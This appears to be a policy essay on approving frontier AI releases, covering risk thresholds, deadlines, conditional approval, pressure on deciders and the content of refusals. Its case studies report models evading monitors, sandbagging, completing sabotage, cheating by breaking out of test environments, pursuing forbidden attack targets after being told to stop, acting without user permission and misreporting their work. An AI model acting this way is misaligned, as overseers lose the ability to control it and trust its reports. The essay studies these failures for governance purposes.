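When the estimated range of risk straddles the limit, the decider can ask what would lower the upper end. If an upper end of 1 in 400 comes from 30 skilled teams who failed to break the safeguards, and the risk is proportional to a team's chance of success, 75 failed attempts in total would lower it to 1 in 1,000. If one team got through, the developer would need about 120 attempts in total. It makes sense to postpone the decision if the developer can run those tests in a few weeks. If it can't, but restricting the model to fewer users would bring the whole range below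 the limit, the decider can approve on that condition. If neither option is available, the decider should refuse.

### When the time limit expires

A deadline needs a rule for what happens if the authority misses it. Under the EU directive on services, silence normally counts as approval, although a state can adopt a different rule for an overriding reason of public interest. In the United States, a company may begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration objects. Automatic approval stops an official from blocking an application by ignoring it. But it also means an understaffed office could approve a dangerous model by doing nothing, and a developer could exploit this by sending 5,000 pages of evidence in the final week.

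If applications are refused automatically when the agency misses its deadline, an agency that fears blame can refuse without giving a reason. Automatic refusal is still the better default for a model that could cause irreversible harm, as long as the agency faces consequences for missing the deadline. For example, the application could then go to a named superior, who must decide within 14 days and publish the reasons. Automatic approval is probably safe enough for a minor update to an approved model.

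### Is a delay worth its cost?

*The figures in this example are invented.* A model could cause $100 billion of harm, and the developer puts the probability at no more than 1 in 1,000. Three more months of safety work would lower that upper bound to 1 in 10,000. Each month of delay costs $30 million in lost revenue and lost benefits to users.

If the decider treats the bounds as the actual probabilities, expected harm is $100 million now and $10 million after the work. The delay therefore avoids $90 million of expected harm and costs $90 million, so the two options are equal.

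The decider should first check whether all three months are equally useful. Suppose progress is fastest at the start:

| Months of work | Bound | Expected harm | Harm avoided that month | Cost of that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000 | $100 million | | |
| 1 | 1 in 2,000 | $50 million | $50 million | $30 million |
| 2 | 1 in 5,000 | $20 million | $30 million | $30 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 | $10 million | $10 million | $30 million |

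Stopping after one month, or after two, is $20 million better than either releasing now or waiting for all three.

A fixed threshold can break the tie without any comparison of costs. If the limit is 1 in 5,000, the developer must wait at least two months, even if each month costs $300 million. If the limit is 1 in 500, the model already qualifies and the tie remains.

The risk of irreversible harm is a reason to wait, because the decider can still release the model after three months but may be unable to undo the damage from a release. A decider who counts irreversible harm at twice its dollar value would put the benefit of the delay at $180 million. The decider has to give the same weight to irreversible harm caused by waiting, such as harm from an attack on a hospital that would have used the model to find its own software flaws.

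An uncertain bound can change the decision in either direction. Suppose a reviewer sees a 5 per cent chance that the safety argument is flawed, and a 1 per cent chance of disaster if it is. Expected harm today is then $145 million. If the developer spends the three months on better safeguards but leaves the doubt about the argument untouched, expected harm falls to about $60 million, and the delay avoids only $85.5 million, slightly less than it costs. If the developer also gets an independent check that cuts the chance of a flaw to 1 per cent, expected harm falls to $20 million and the delay avoids $125 million. The case for postponing therefore depends more on what the developer does with the three months than on the date.

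An upper bound is also a cautious figure. If the best estimates of the risk are 1 in 4,000 now and 1 in 20,000 later, the delay avoids only $20 million of expected harm. The decision-maker should use the upper bound to check the threshold and the best estimate to weigh costs. Using the upper bound for both would overstate the benefit of every delay for developers with little test data.

### Approval with conditions

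Conditions can bring a model within the limit when it would otherwise fail. The decision-maker should ask what each condition has to achieve, because one that sounds strict may not affect how the model could cause harm.

Restricting a model to **selected users** works only if it keeps the model away from people who would misuse it. It fails if someone steals a customer's password or if an employee of an approved company misuses the model. It can also fail gradually as the list grows, because a developer can check 40 organisations by hand but not 40,000.

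**Disabling a function** has to close every route to the harm, including unadvertised ones. Stix and colleagues advise reviewing every action a tool would allow, then giving the system only the permissions it needs for its task. They warn that a more advanced system might persuade a poorly informed user to grant it more permissions. Blocks on dangerous requests can also fail when users get round them or when the blocks stop legitimate users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra's safeguards might interrupt work unrelated to cybersecurity. A ChatGPT user may be able to review a flagged action, but a task running through OpenAI's programming interface stops. Frequent false alarms give customers a reason to demand looser rules, and users who see many warnings may stop reading them.

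**Monitoring** has two separate tasks, detecting misuse and stopping it before harm occurs. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI model in training found a way onto the internet. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. But OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the training run, Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports. That delay would be short enough to stop an attack that takes a day, but not one that takes an hour. Monitoring is also expensive. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead at about 20 per cent, so a company under pressure to cut costs has a reason to monitor less.

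An **expiry date** must force a new decision based on new evidence. It fails if renewal becomes a formality, or if so many businesses depend on the model that nobody is willing to switch it off. A developer can reduce the second problem by keeping an older model ready as a replacement.

None of these conditions can be enforced once the developer has published the weights.

### How developers decide now

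OpenAI staff write one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group reads both and may consult independent experts, but doesn't have to. Under the Preparedness Framework, the group can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can reject the group's advice. A committee of the board oversees these decisions, and the company announced in 2024 that the committee and the full board could delay a release. Employees can request a summary of the results and the group's recommendation, and can report suspected breaches of the framework.

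This arrangement has been changing. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework as its models approached the highest level. Since then the company has required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before external release. But OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says these decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, which sounds weaker than the earlier rule that all of the group's recommendations go to leadership for a decision. It is also unclear how many of the staff who produced the reports remain. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) says the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but that the company disputes this.

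Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy puts more weight on regular reports. Version 3, which dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all of the company's public models and some internal ones, and weighs their risks against their benefits. According to *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026), internal experts write the report and collect comments, then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it.

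If a report relies mainly on marginal risk, arguing that the model adds little to what others can already do, it also needs approval from the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic. A company that wants to release a model is tempted to argue this, so it is sensible to require approval from people who won't profit. The Trust can also ask for an outside review and must approve the choice of reviewer.

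Google DeepMind uses early-warning tests to detect when a model is approaching a dangerous level of ability. The company assesses the risk, adds safeguards and then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. It also writes a safety case if the model has reached one of the company's Critical Capability Levels. Samadi sees this formal acceptance of risk as the step that connects testing with deployment. In the 2025 versions of its framework, the company left approval to internal governance bodies.

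All three companies let insiders overrule their safety staff. Only Anthropic's policy requires approval from people without a financial stake, and only for some decisions. None of these procedures gives outsiders a veto.

### GPT-6 Astra: released with restrictions

OpenAI's decision on Astra took less than four weeks. On 7 August, OpenAI put the burden of proof on itself by treating a failure to rule out the Critical level as a reason to act. By 1 September, it had stronger evidence from tests led by experts. Astra had taken control of a computer through a well-protected web browser, and had combined several previously unknown flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control.

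By default, the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development at this level until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. After the two-week pause in training, OpenAI continued smaller projects under stricter controls. It was also rewriting the framework in August, so it was apparently setting the standard while judging Astra by it.

OpenAI gave two main reasons for approving the release: its safeguards would stop people from using the model for serious attacks, and the model was unlikely to attack anything on its own. To test the second claim, it gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and left a tempting way to cheat by breaking into the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of tests and Astra never did. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 48 per cent for Sol on what appears to be the same kind of test. Astra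 also received about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

The conditions covered users, functions and monitoring. OpenAI released the model first to a limited set of organisations, then to paying customers over the following days. Defenders were to get the advanced cyber functions after the first testers, through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Accounts that looked risky got a version that refused more requests. Monitors checked the model's reasoning and actions whenever it used tools, and could stop a task.

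OpenAI also published evidence against its own decision. Astra revealed less in its written reasoning than its predecessor did. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection and sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI replied that these results came mostly from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring. That is a fair point about how Astra is likely to behave, but it doesn't show that the monitors would work if the model behaved badly.

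The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found a more worrying result when it ran Astra in simulated cyber exercises before its release. Astra completed a forbidden attack on software that others depend on in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. It sometimes continued after testers told it that unlisted targets were off limits. The institute ran the exercises with OpenAI's standard safeguards switched off, and Astra may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation. But OpenAI had also switched off safeguards for the test in which Astra never cheated, so the choice of test explains more of the difference than the safeguards do. A decider who saw only one of the two results would be misled about the risk.

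OpenAI published a long system card, the technical report that accompanies a model, with sections on outside evaluations. Its two main announcements about the decision gave no probability of severe harm and did not report what the Safety Advisory Group had recommended or whether anyone had disagreed. Outsiders can therefore judge much of the evidence but not how OpenAI weighed it.

OpenAI released Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November and charged 20 per cent less for use through its programming interface, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

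### GPT-6.1 Astra: held back

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but announced on 28 September that it would not. The new model was better at finishing difficult tasks and less likely to give up. But it sometimes carried on without asking the user's permission, or used outside tools when that was unsafe. It also gave less accurate accounts of what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits. The company planned to find the cause and keep improving the underlying model.

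The timing made it easy to confuse the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra with the training incident of 20 September, which led OpenAI to pause training of its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI said the incident involved a different model, so the decision on Astra was apparently based only on its test results.

The public learned much less about this decision than about the release of Astra. Most of the reasons came from Jain's interview with the Wall Street Journal. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) contains no test scores or pass mark. A company that holds back its own product owes outsiders less explanation than one that exposes them to a risk, but a published pass mark would have helped people judge the next release.

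By December OpenAI had still not released GPT-6.1 Astra and had replaced it with GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the new model arrived nearly two months after the company scrapped the earlier one. OpenAI reported in the system card that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as the original Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its users and makers intend. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, credits OpenAI with reporting problems plainly but argues that similar scores mean the company is losing ground, because newer models are better at recognising tests.

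Inaccurate reporting was one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. Its successor may report more accurately than Astra but still slightly less accurately than the original, or OpenAI may have accepted a fault in November that it had rejected in September. Outsiders can't tell which without a pass mark or Astra's scores.

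## Keep the decision sound under political and commercial pressure

Commercial pressure may have helped GPT-6.2 Astra reach the market after OpenAI held back its predecessor, but even people inside the company may find it hard to tell whether it did. Pressure usually changes how long reviewers spend, whom they ask, or what they accept as proof, and seldom comes as an order to ignore a danger. The paperwork can still look complete afterwards.

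### Deadlines

The most direct evidence on deadlines comes from medicine. In 1992 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge drug companies fees, and in return the FDA promised to decide most applications within a fixed time. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, compared drugs approved in the last two months before their deadlines with drugs approved at other times. The odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for the drugs approved near the deadline. Withdrawals are rare, so this estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.3 to 27.8.

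The FDA replied that it could not reproduce the numbers. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that an FDA deputy director, Douglas Throckmorton, also objected that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. Carpenter admitted that his team had missed four or five warnings, said that the FDA's own records had errors too, and published corrected figures. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety Risks*, 15 per cent of the 88 drugs approved near the deadline had later safety problems, against 5 per cent of the other 226. The original figures were 14 and 3 per cent. At the lower revised rate, about nine fewer of the 88 drugs would have had safety problems. The two sides apparently also classified approvals differently, since the revised study counted only 88 of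 314 drugs as approved near the deadline.

A harder objection is that difficult safety questions, rather than the deadline, may cause the later harm. A drug that raises such questions takes longer to review, so it is more likely both to reach the deadline and to harm someone later. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli criticised a 2012 follow-up by Carpenter and other colleagues for leaving out obvious alternative explanations of this kind and for errors in the data.

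*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) partly avoids this problem by studying dates unrelated to when a company applied. It finds that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays, and that drugs approved then are linked to more hospital admissions, life-threatening incidents and deaths. Reviewers might still leave their hardest cases until the end of the year. But two different kinds of deadline are now linked to worse safety, so an authority should assume that hurried approvals are somewhat riskier. The Cato Institute's brief of the same name suggests spreading approvals more evenly over the year, or giving some of the drugs approved in busy periods a second review before the final go-ahead. An AI regulator with a 30-day limit could give the same second review to any model it approves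 on day 29 or 30.

Nuclear power is a current example. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, which gives the commission 18 months to decide on a new reactor and 12 months to decide whether an old one may keep running. It enforces these limits by capping the hourly fees the commission can recover, so a slow review costs the agency money. The case for reform has some substance. According to the order, only two of the reactors authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation, which suggests that the regulator may have been blocking safe plants for decades.

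Three weeks later the president dismissed one of the five commissioners, Christopher Hanson, whose term ran until 2029. In July 2025 E&E News reported that an official from the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, had told the commission's leaders to expect to "rubber stamp" reactors that the energy or defence departments had already tested. In December the commission's staff finished their safety review of TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming in about 18 months, well ahead of the original schedule. About two-thirds of that review took place before the order, so the order cannot fully explain the speed. The speed also doesn't show that the staff missed anything. Reactors take years to build, so it will be a long time before accident records can settle whether they did. Until then, outsiders can watch whether the commission's conclusions change after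 a dismissal or a private meeting without any change in the technical evidence.

### Having to prove danger

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Forecasters expected freezing weather, and the engineers feared that the rubber seals in the boosters would be too stiff to close the joints. They wanted to wait until the seals were at least 12°C, the coldest they had been at any earlier launch. NASA's managers attacked the evidence. Thiokol's managers asked for a break, during which one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company then approved the launch over its engineers' objections. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

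Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers who opposed launching the space shuttle Challenger, told the presidential commission on the accident that they had been expected to prove beyond doubt that the launch was unsafe, the reverse of normal practice. They couldn't, because they had little data from cold launches. The evidence was stronger than anyone realised the evening before the launch, when the discussion compared only flights with damaged seals. The commission added the undamaged flights and found that heat had damaged seals on all four flights launched at about 17°C or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. Under the usual burden of proof, the engineers' incomplete charts would have been enough to postpone the launch.

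The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, asked people at NASA how often they expected to lose a shuttle. Working engineers gave figures of around 1 in 100 flights, and managers as low as 1 in 100,000. He remarked that the managers' figure implied launching a shuttle every day for 300 years and losing only one. Earlier solid-fuel rockets had failed about once in 25 flights. By the time the shuttle retired in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

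A wide gap between the estimates of the people who do the work and the people who report on it is a sign of pressure, but it is visible only if someone asks both groups and records their answers. Minutes can also show that the burden of proof was reversed, if only the objectors had to supply numbers.

Frontier developers also have to decide with inconclusive evidence. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" for biological weapons, in which its models have too much biological knowledge for the company to argue that the risk is low, but the tests aren't enough to show that it is high. A large laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it finished. Anthropic added the safeguards anyway, so in this case it kept the burden of proof on itself.

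### Rivals' progress and the dropped pledge

A competitor's launch puts pressure on a developer even if nobody mentions it. Anthropic's rules now take this pressure into account. Under its first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, replaced that commitment in February with narrower ones that depend on competitors.

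The new commitments to delay cover only "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by their ability to automate or dramatically speed up AI research. They apply in two situations:

- Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is about to have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead".
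- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither applies if a rival is close behind and careless, which is when the commercial pressure to release is likely to be greatest. In April Anthropic clarified that it could still pause in other circumstances, and by July its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, then at version 3.4, stated that the company "would strongly consider" doing so. Anthropic did delay training that November, but pausing in such circumstances is still at the company's discretion.

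Anthropic's main argument for easing its safety restrictions is that total risk depends on all developers. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic adds that federal politics has turned against regulation and that it may not be able to build the strongest safeguards alone. It cites a report in which the research organisation RAND found that its own highest security standard for model weights was not currently achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies.

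A strict rule can also discourage honesty and so make the evidence less reliable. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old rule gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because declaring it could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

Williams and Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI, think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They doubt that a report admitting to high risk will get as much attention from governments as an actual pause, which would have shown that the danger was serious. Other companies copied the original policy and may now copy the retreat without adopting the new reports that came with it. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, saw the change as a sign that safety methods were falling behind. He told TIME that Anthropic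 had moved into "triage mode", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026).

Critics also felt misled. A footnote in the old policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself. One commenter on LessWrong quoted an earlier promise to delay "if needed" and thought it would be odd to read into it an unstated exception for when rivals don't delay. Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep.

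The fact that rivals will carry on is not enough to support the collective-action argument. Suppose a rival's model adds a yearly risk of disaster of 1 in 500 whatever Anthropic does, and Anthropic's own model adds 1 in 1,000. Releasing Anthropic's model still increases the total risk by half. Delay makes the world less safe only if it makes the rival's model more dangerous, or if being at the front lets Anthropic reduce other people's risks by more than it adds. Both are possible, but they are forecasts by a company that profits if they are true. Every other developer can make the same argument. If two careful companies are level and both have a "significant lead" clause, the clause requires neither to wait.

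A rival's progress can be a legitimate reason to release a model, as long as the decision-maker keeps it separate from the safety finding. The record should state the model's risks first, then the effect of delaying its release. If the discussion of the test results mentions a competitor's launch date, the decision-maker has probably mixed the two.

### Moving the threshold

NASA's original design allowed no hot-gas damage to the shuttle's seals. When damage appeared on early flights and nothing worse happened, engineers and managers accepted a little, then more. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), called this the normalisation of deviance. She argued that managers had mostly followed their own rules, which had loosened as shuttles kept returning safely with damaged seals.

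Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how hard it can be to judge such a change from outside. Until February 2026, one threshold was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If a model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to make a written case that it had dealt with the resulting risks. On 10 February, Anthropic's log of policy changes (2026) recorded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but that ruling it out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and relied on more subjective judgement than the company would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a higher one, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one year.

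Anthropic then revised the definition twice. Since July, the threshold does not count as crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI tools. The company said it wanted to detect the start of runaway self-improvement and had found this difficult to define. That explanation is plausible, and Anthropic had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 without waiting for the model to cross the threshold. But a company that wanted to avoid an inconvenient threshold could have made the same changes and given the same reasons.

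Reviewers should therefore check when a threshold changed. A change made just as a model approaches the threshold deserves suspicion, even if the new threshold is better. A simple remedy is to judge the pending model by the old rule and apply the new rule only to later models.

### Dependence on the applicant

In 2008 drug companies' fees paid for about half of the $680 million that the FDA spent on reviewing new drugs. The fees came with review deadlines, but the agency's reliance on them doesn't prove that it favoured the companies.

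The best evidence on financial pressure comes from an experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, found that under this system auditors reported 7 per cent of plants breaking the limit for particulates, when 59 per cent actually did. For a random half of 473 plants, the researchers assigned auditors by lot, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show how much of the improvement came from the payment alone.

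The decision-maker's dependence on the applicant's information is harder to fix. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) note in *An FDA for AI* that a drug regulator sees clinical trials and their results at roughly the same time as the company, and that outside scientists help to design the trials. An AI developer can test in private. If every test in an application comes from the applicant, or from an evaluator whose next contract depends on the applicant, the decision-maker should ask for at least one from an independent source.

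### Pressure to refuse

Most of the evidence so far concerns approvals. The most common pressure to refuse approval is fear of blame, which a single alarming report can trigger.

Germany suspended AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine in March 2021 after doctors reported seven cases of a rare blood clot in the brain among 1.6 million people who had received it. More than a dozen other European countries also suspended it. Within days the EU's medicines regulator said that the benefits outweighed the risks, and most of the countries resumed vaccinations, several of them only for older people. The link to the clots turned out to be real. The reports were worth investigating, but stopping completely during a deadly epidemic also did harm, and each suspension made it harder for the next government to keep using the vaccine.

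A rough calculation can help put an alarming report in proportion. Suppose that 5 in 100 approved models are above the risk limit, and that alarming reports appear for 80 per cent of those and, wrongly, for 20 per cent of the rest. A model that attracts such a report then has only about a 17 per cent chance of being above the limit. That is high enough to justify urgent tests, and perhaps a short suspension if the possible harm is severe, but not a permanent withdrawal. *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse Than an “FDA For AI”* (Londoño, 2026) reports that, in the case of Anthropic's Fable, the government relied on verbal evidence and never published an expert evaluation.

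Established companies may also want the authority to refuse their rivals' applications. Many US states require a hospital to obtain a certificate of need before it expands, and existing hospitals can object to a rival's application. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the main cost of approval regulation is the testing. A $20 million test programme would hardly affect a developer with $20 billion in revenue, but most start-ups could not afford it. When the loudest warnings about a new model come from its competitors, the authority should still check them, since competitors know where to look for problems, but it should also publish who raised them.

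### The retaliation argument

Londoño, of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that any agency with a veto over AI models would end up punishing companies the government dislikes. He thinks the danger is particularly high for AI because models produce speech, which politicians have reasons to control. His main evidence is the government's unexpected use of export controls against Anthropic in June 2026. He concludes that a developer that declines a "voluntary" test will probably face retaliation.

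Defenders of licensing can reply that this happened without a licensing law. A government that wants to hurt a company can find some power to use against it, but a statute would at least limit the permitted reasons. Londoño concedes much of this. He still thinks FDA-style approval is a bad way to govern AI, but he accepts that an established process ties decisions to specific risks and gives companies due process and some predictability. If Congress created such a process, the agency would have to publish its reasoning and allow appeals. He wants Congress to pass a narrower law that covers only significant risks.

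The reply is sound, but it works less well for AI than for drugs. Toxicologists know most of the ways a drug can damage a liver, so an official who invents a new objection will stand out. Carpenter and Ezell warn that regulators of frontier AI would face deep uncertainty about the possible harms and would struggle even to define the product. An official could therefore more easily pass off a bad reason as caution. They also observe that drug companies behave well in front of the regulator because their profits depend on future approvals. For the same reason, an AI company with a new model every few months may put up with unfair treatment rather than sue.

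A licensing law would therefore reduce the danger of retaliation without removing it. Comparing cases is one way to look for retaliation. If two models have similar test results and the authority restricts only the one whose maker has criticised the government, the authority owes the public an explanation.

### Democratic direction

Elected politicians are entitled to influence an authority, and experts who call every instruction "interference" claim a power they were not given. Voters may reasonably want faster or stricter approvals. A legislature can raise the tolerated risk from 1 in 1,000 a year to 1 in 500, or lower it to 1 in 5,000, but it can't decide that a model with a risk of 1 in 500 has a risk of 1 in 1,000.

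Political direction is easier to accept when it is public, rests on a legal power, applies to every applicant and comes before anyone knows whom it will help. The 18-month limit for new reactors meets most of these tests, even if it proves unwise. A private instruction to approve a particular reactor or a phone call to ask testers to soften a finding would fail them.

Emergencies are difficult because a minister may need to act against one model the same night. The law can allow this if the minister personally signs the order and gives the authority written reasons, and if the order lapses unless the authority confirms it. The technical staff should then record their own view of the evidence, whether or not it supports the minister.

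### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

The evidence is strongest for **independent funding**, because the Gujarat experiment assigned plants at random. An AI authority could charge all large developers a levy, put the money in a common pool and choose the evaluators itself. Anthropic's rules provide some of this independence. They give its Long-Term Benefit Trust a say over outside reviews and bar reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to anyone there, but Anthropic still proposes the reviewers. Unless the Trust asks for a full review, one is compulsory only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information.

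Medical research provides good evidence for **fixing thresholds in advance**. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined large heart-disease trials funded by the US government. Among those published before 2000, when researchers did not have to declare their main outcome publicly beforehand, 17 of 30 reported a significant benefit. After declaration became standard, only 2 of 25 did. Other changes in medicine may explain part of this large drop. The safeguard is weaker when the decision-maker can rewrite the threshold, as Anthropic's board can after consulting the Trust.

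**Multi-member panels** have some experimental support. Alan Blinder and John Morgan (2005) had students make simulated interest-rate decisions and found that groups of five did better than individuals and took no longer. If three people each judge correctly 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority is right about 90 per cent of the time. But people under the same pressure tend to make the same mistakes. Several managers took part in the decision to launch Challenger, and they all knew that NASA wanted to go ahead.

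The evidence for **fixed terms** is weaker and comes mostly from central banks. Countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation in the decades before 1990, but those countries may have disliked inflation more to begin with. A fixed term protects an official only if the courts enforce it, as Hanson's dismissal shows.

The evidence on **publishing reasons and dissents** is mixed. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage (2008) found that US Federal Reserve officials became less willing to voice disagreement after learning in 1993 that the public would eventually read transcripts of their meetings. An authority should therefore publish the final reasons and any signed dissents, but keep the discussion confidential for some years. Dissenters also need protection from their employer. Anthropic shares its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees and promises not to retaliate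 against those who report breaches, which should make it harder to suppress an objection.

**Logging contacts** is the safeguard with the least evidence that it works. US law already requires officials in some formal proceedings to put private approaches on the public record, but there is little research on whether this changes their decisions. A log can miss informal conversations, such as one at a dinner, but it is still worth keeping because it costs almost nothing and lets a court compare the date of a minister's call with the date the authority changed its position.

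## After a refusal: reasons, resubmission and reconsideration

An authority that resists pressure to approve a model will soon hear from the developer again. If the authority says only that the model "isn't safe enough", the developer can't tell whether to fix the model, point out a mistake or challenge the decision.

### What a refusal should contain

The table shows the five parts of a refusal, filled in for the hospital example. The limit on added risk is still 1 in 1,000 a year, but this time two of the 30 skilled teams got past the safeguards.

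| Part | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Finding | Version 4 may not go on general release with its coding tools switched on |
| Evidence | Two of 30 teams got through within two weeks, both by splitting a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces |
| Threshold missed | The added risk could be as high as 1 in 500 a year, and the limit is 1 in 1,000 |
| Cure | Close this gap and show that 30 new teams can't get through, or apply for a release to vetted customers only |
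| Routes and time limits | New application at any time, reconsideration within 30 days, appeal within 60 days |

The developer can check the third row. Two of 30 attempts succeeded, so the authority can say with 95 per cent confidence only that no more than about 20 per cent of similar groups would get through, or ten of the 50 groups that want to attack. If the model raises each of those ten groups' chance of a break-in by one percentage point, and one break-in in 50 leads to disaster, the added risk is 10 × 0.01 × 0.02, or 1 in 500. A developer that disagrees can say whether it disputes the test, the number of groups or the limit.

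Officials will be tempted to leave out of a refusal what the developer must fix, because including it can look like a promise to approve. If the developer fixes the fault and the authority then raises a different objection, months of work may have been wasted. But no authority can ignore a danger just because it noticed the danger late. A fair compromise is for the first refusal to list every fault the authority knows of, and for the authority to explain any later objection that it could have raised then.

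*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a process for approving frontier models that borrows from US aircraft certification. While a model is still in training, the regulator would write down each requirement for deployment, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model meets it. If the regulator then refused approval, it could name the requirement that the model had failed to meet. The proposal acknowledges that writing a complete list of requirements is one of its main difficulties, so the regulator would still need the power to refuse a model over a danger that nobody had listed.

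### Summarising secret evidence

Some of the evidence may come from an informant or an intercepted message. The authority can usually disclose what it learned without revealing how. Suppose an informant reports that a criminal group bought access to the model through resold accounts and used it to write working attacks. In its refusal, the authority can state that the account checks don't prevent resale, that at least one group has exploited this, and how confident it is in the report. The developer can fix its account checks without knowing who the informant is.

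Under the US Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, a judge in a criminal case may let prosecutors replace a secret document with a summary if the defendant can still make substantially the same defence. A summary given to a developer should similarly contain enough for the developer to repair the fault or argue that it doesn't exist. If no summary can do this, someone with a security clearance from outside the authority should read the full file and confirm that it supports the finding.

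The authority also has a reason to keep some of its tests secret. If it hands over every prompt that the model failed, the developer can train the model on those prompts and pass the next test without removing the underlying weakness. The authority does better to describe the type of failure and give a few examples. The public needs reasons too, but until the developer has repaired the fault, the published version should leave out anything that would help an attacker.

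### Choosing the remedy

The right remedy depends on what went wrong.

- **Resubmission** if the system, or the evidence for it, was deficient.
- **Reconsideration** if the decision overlooked something that was already in the file.
- **Appeal** if the two sides agree on the facts but disagree on the law or on a matter of judgement.

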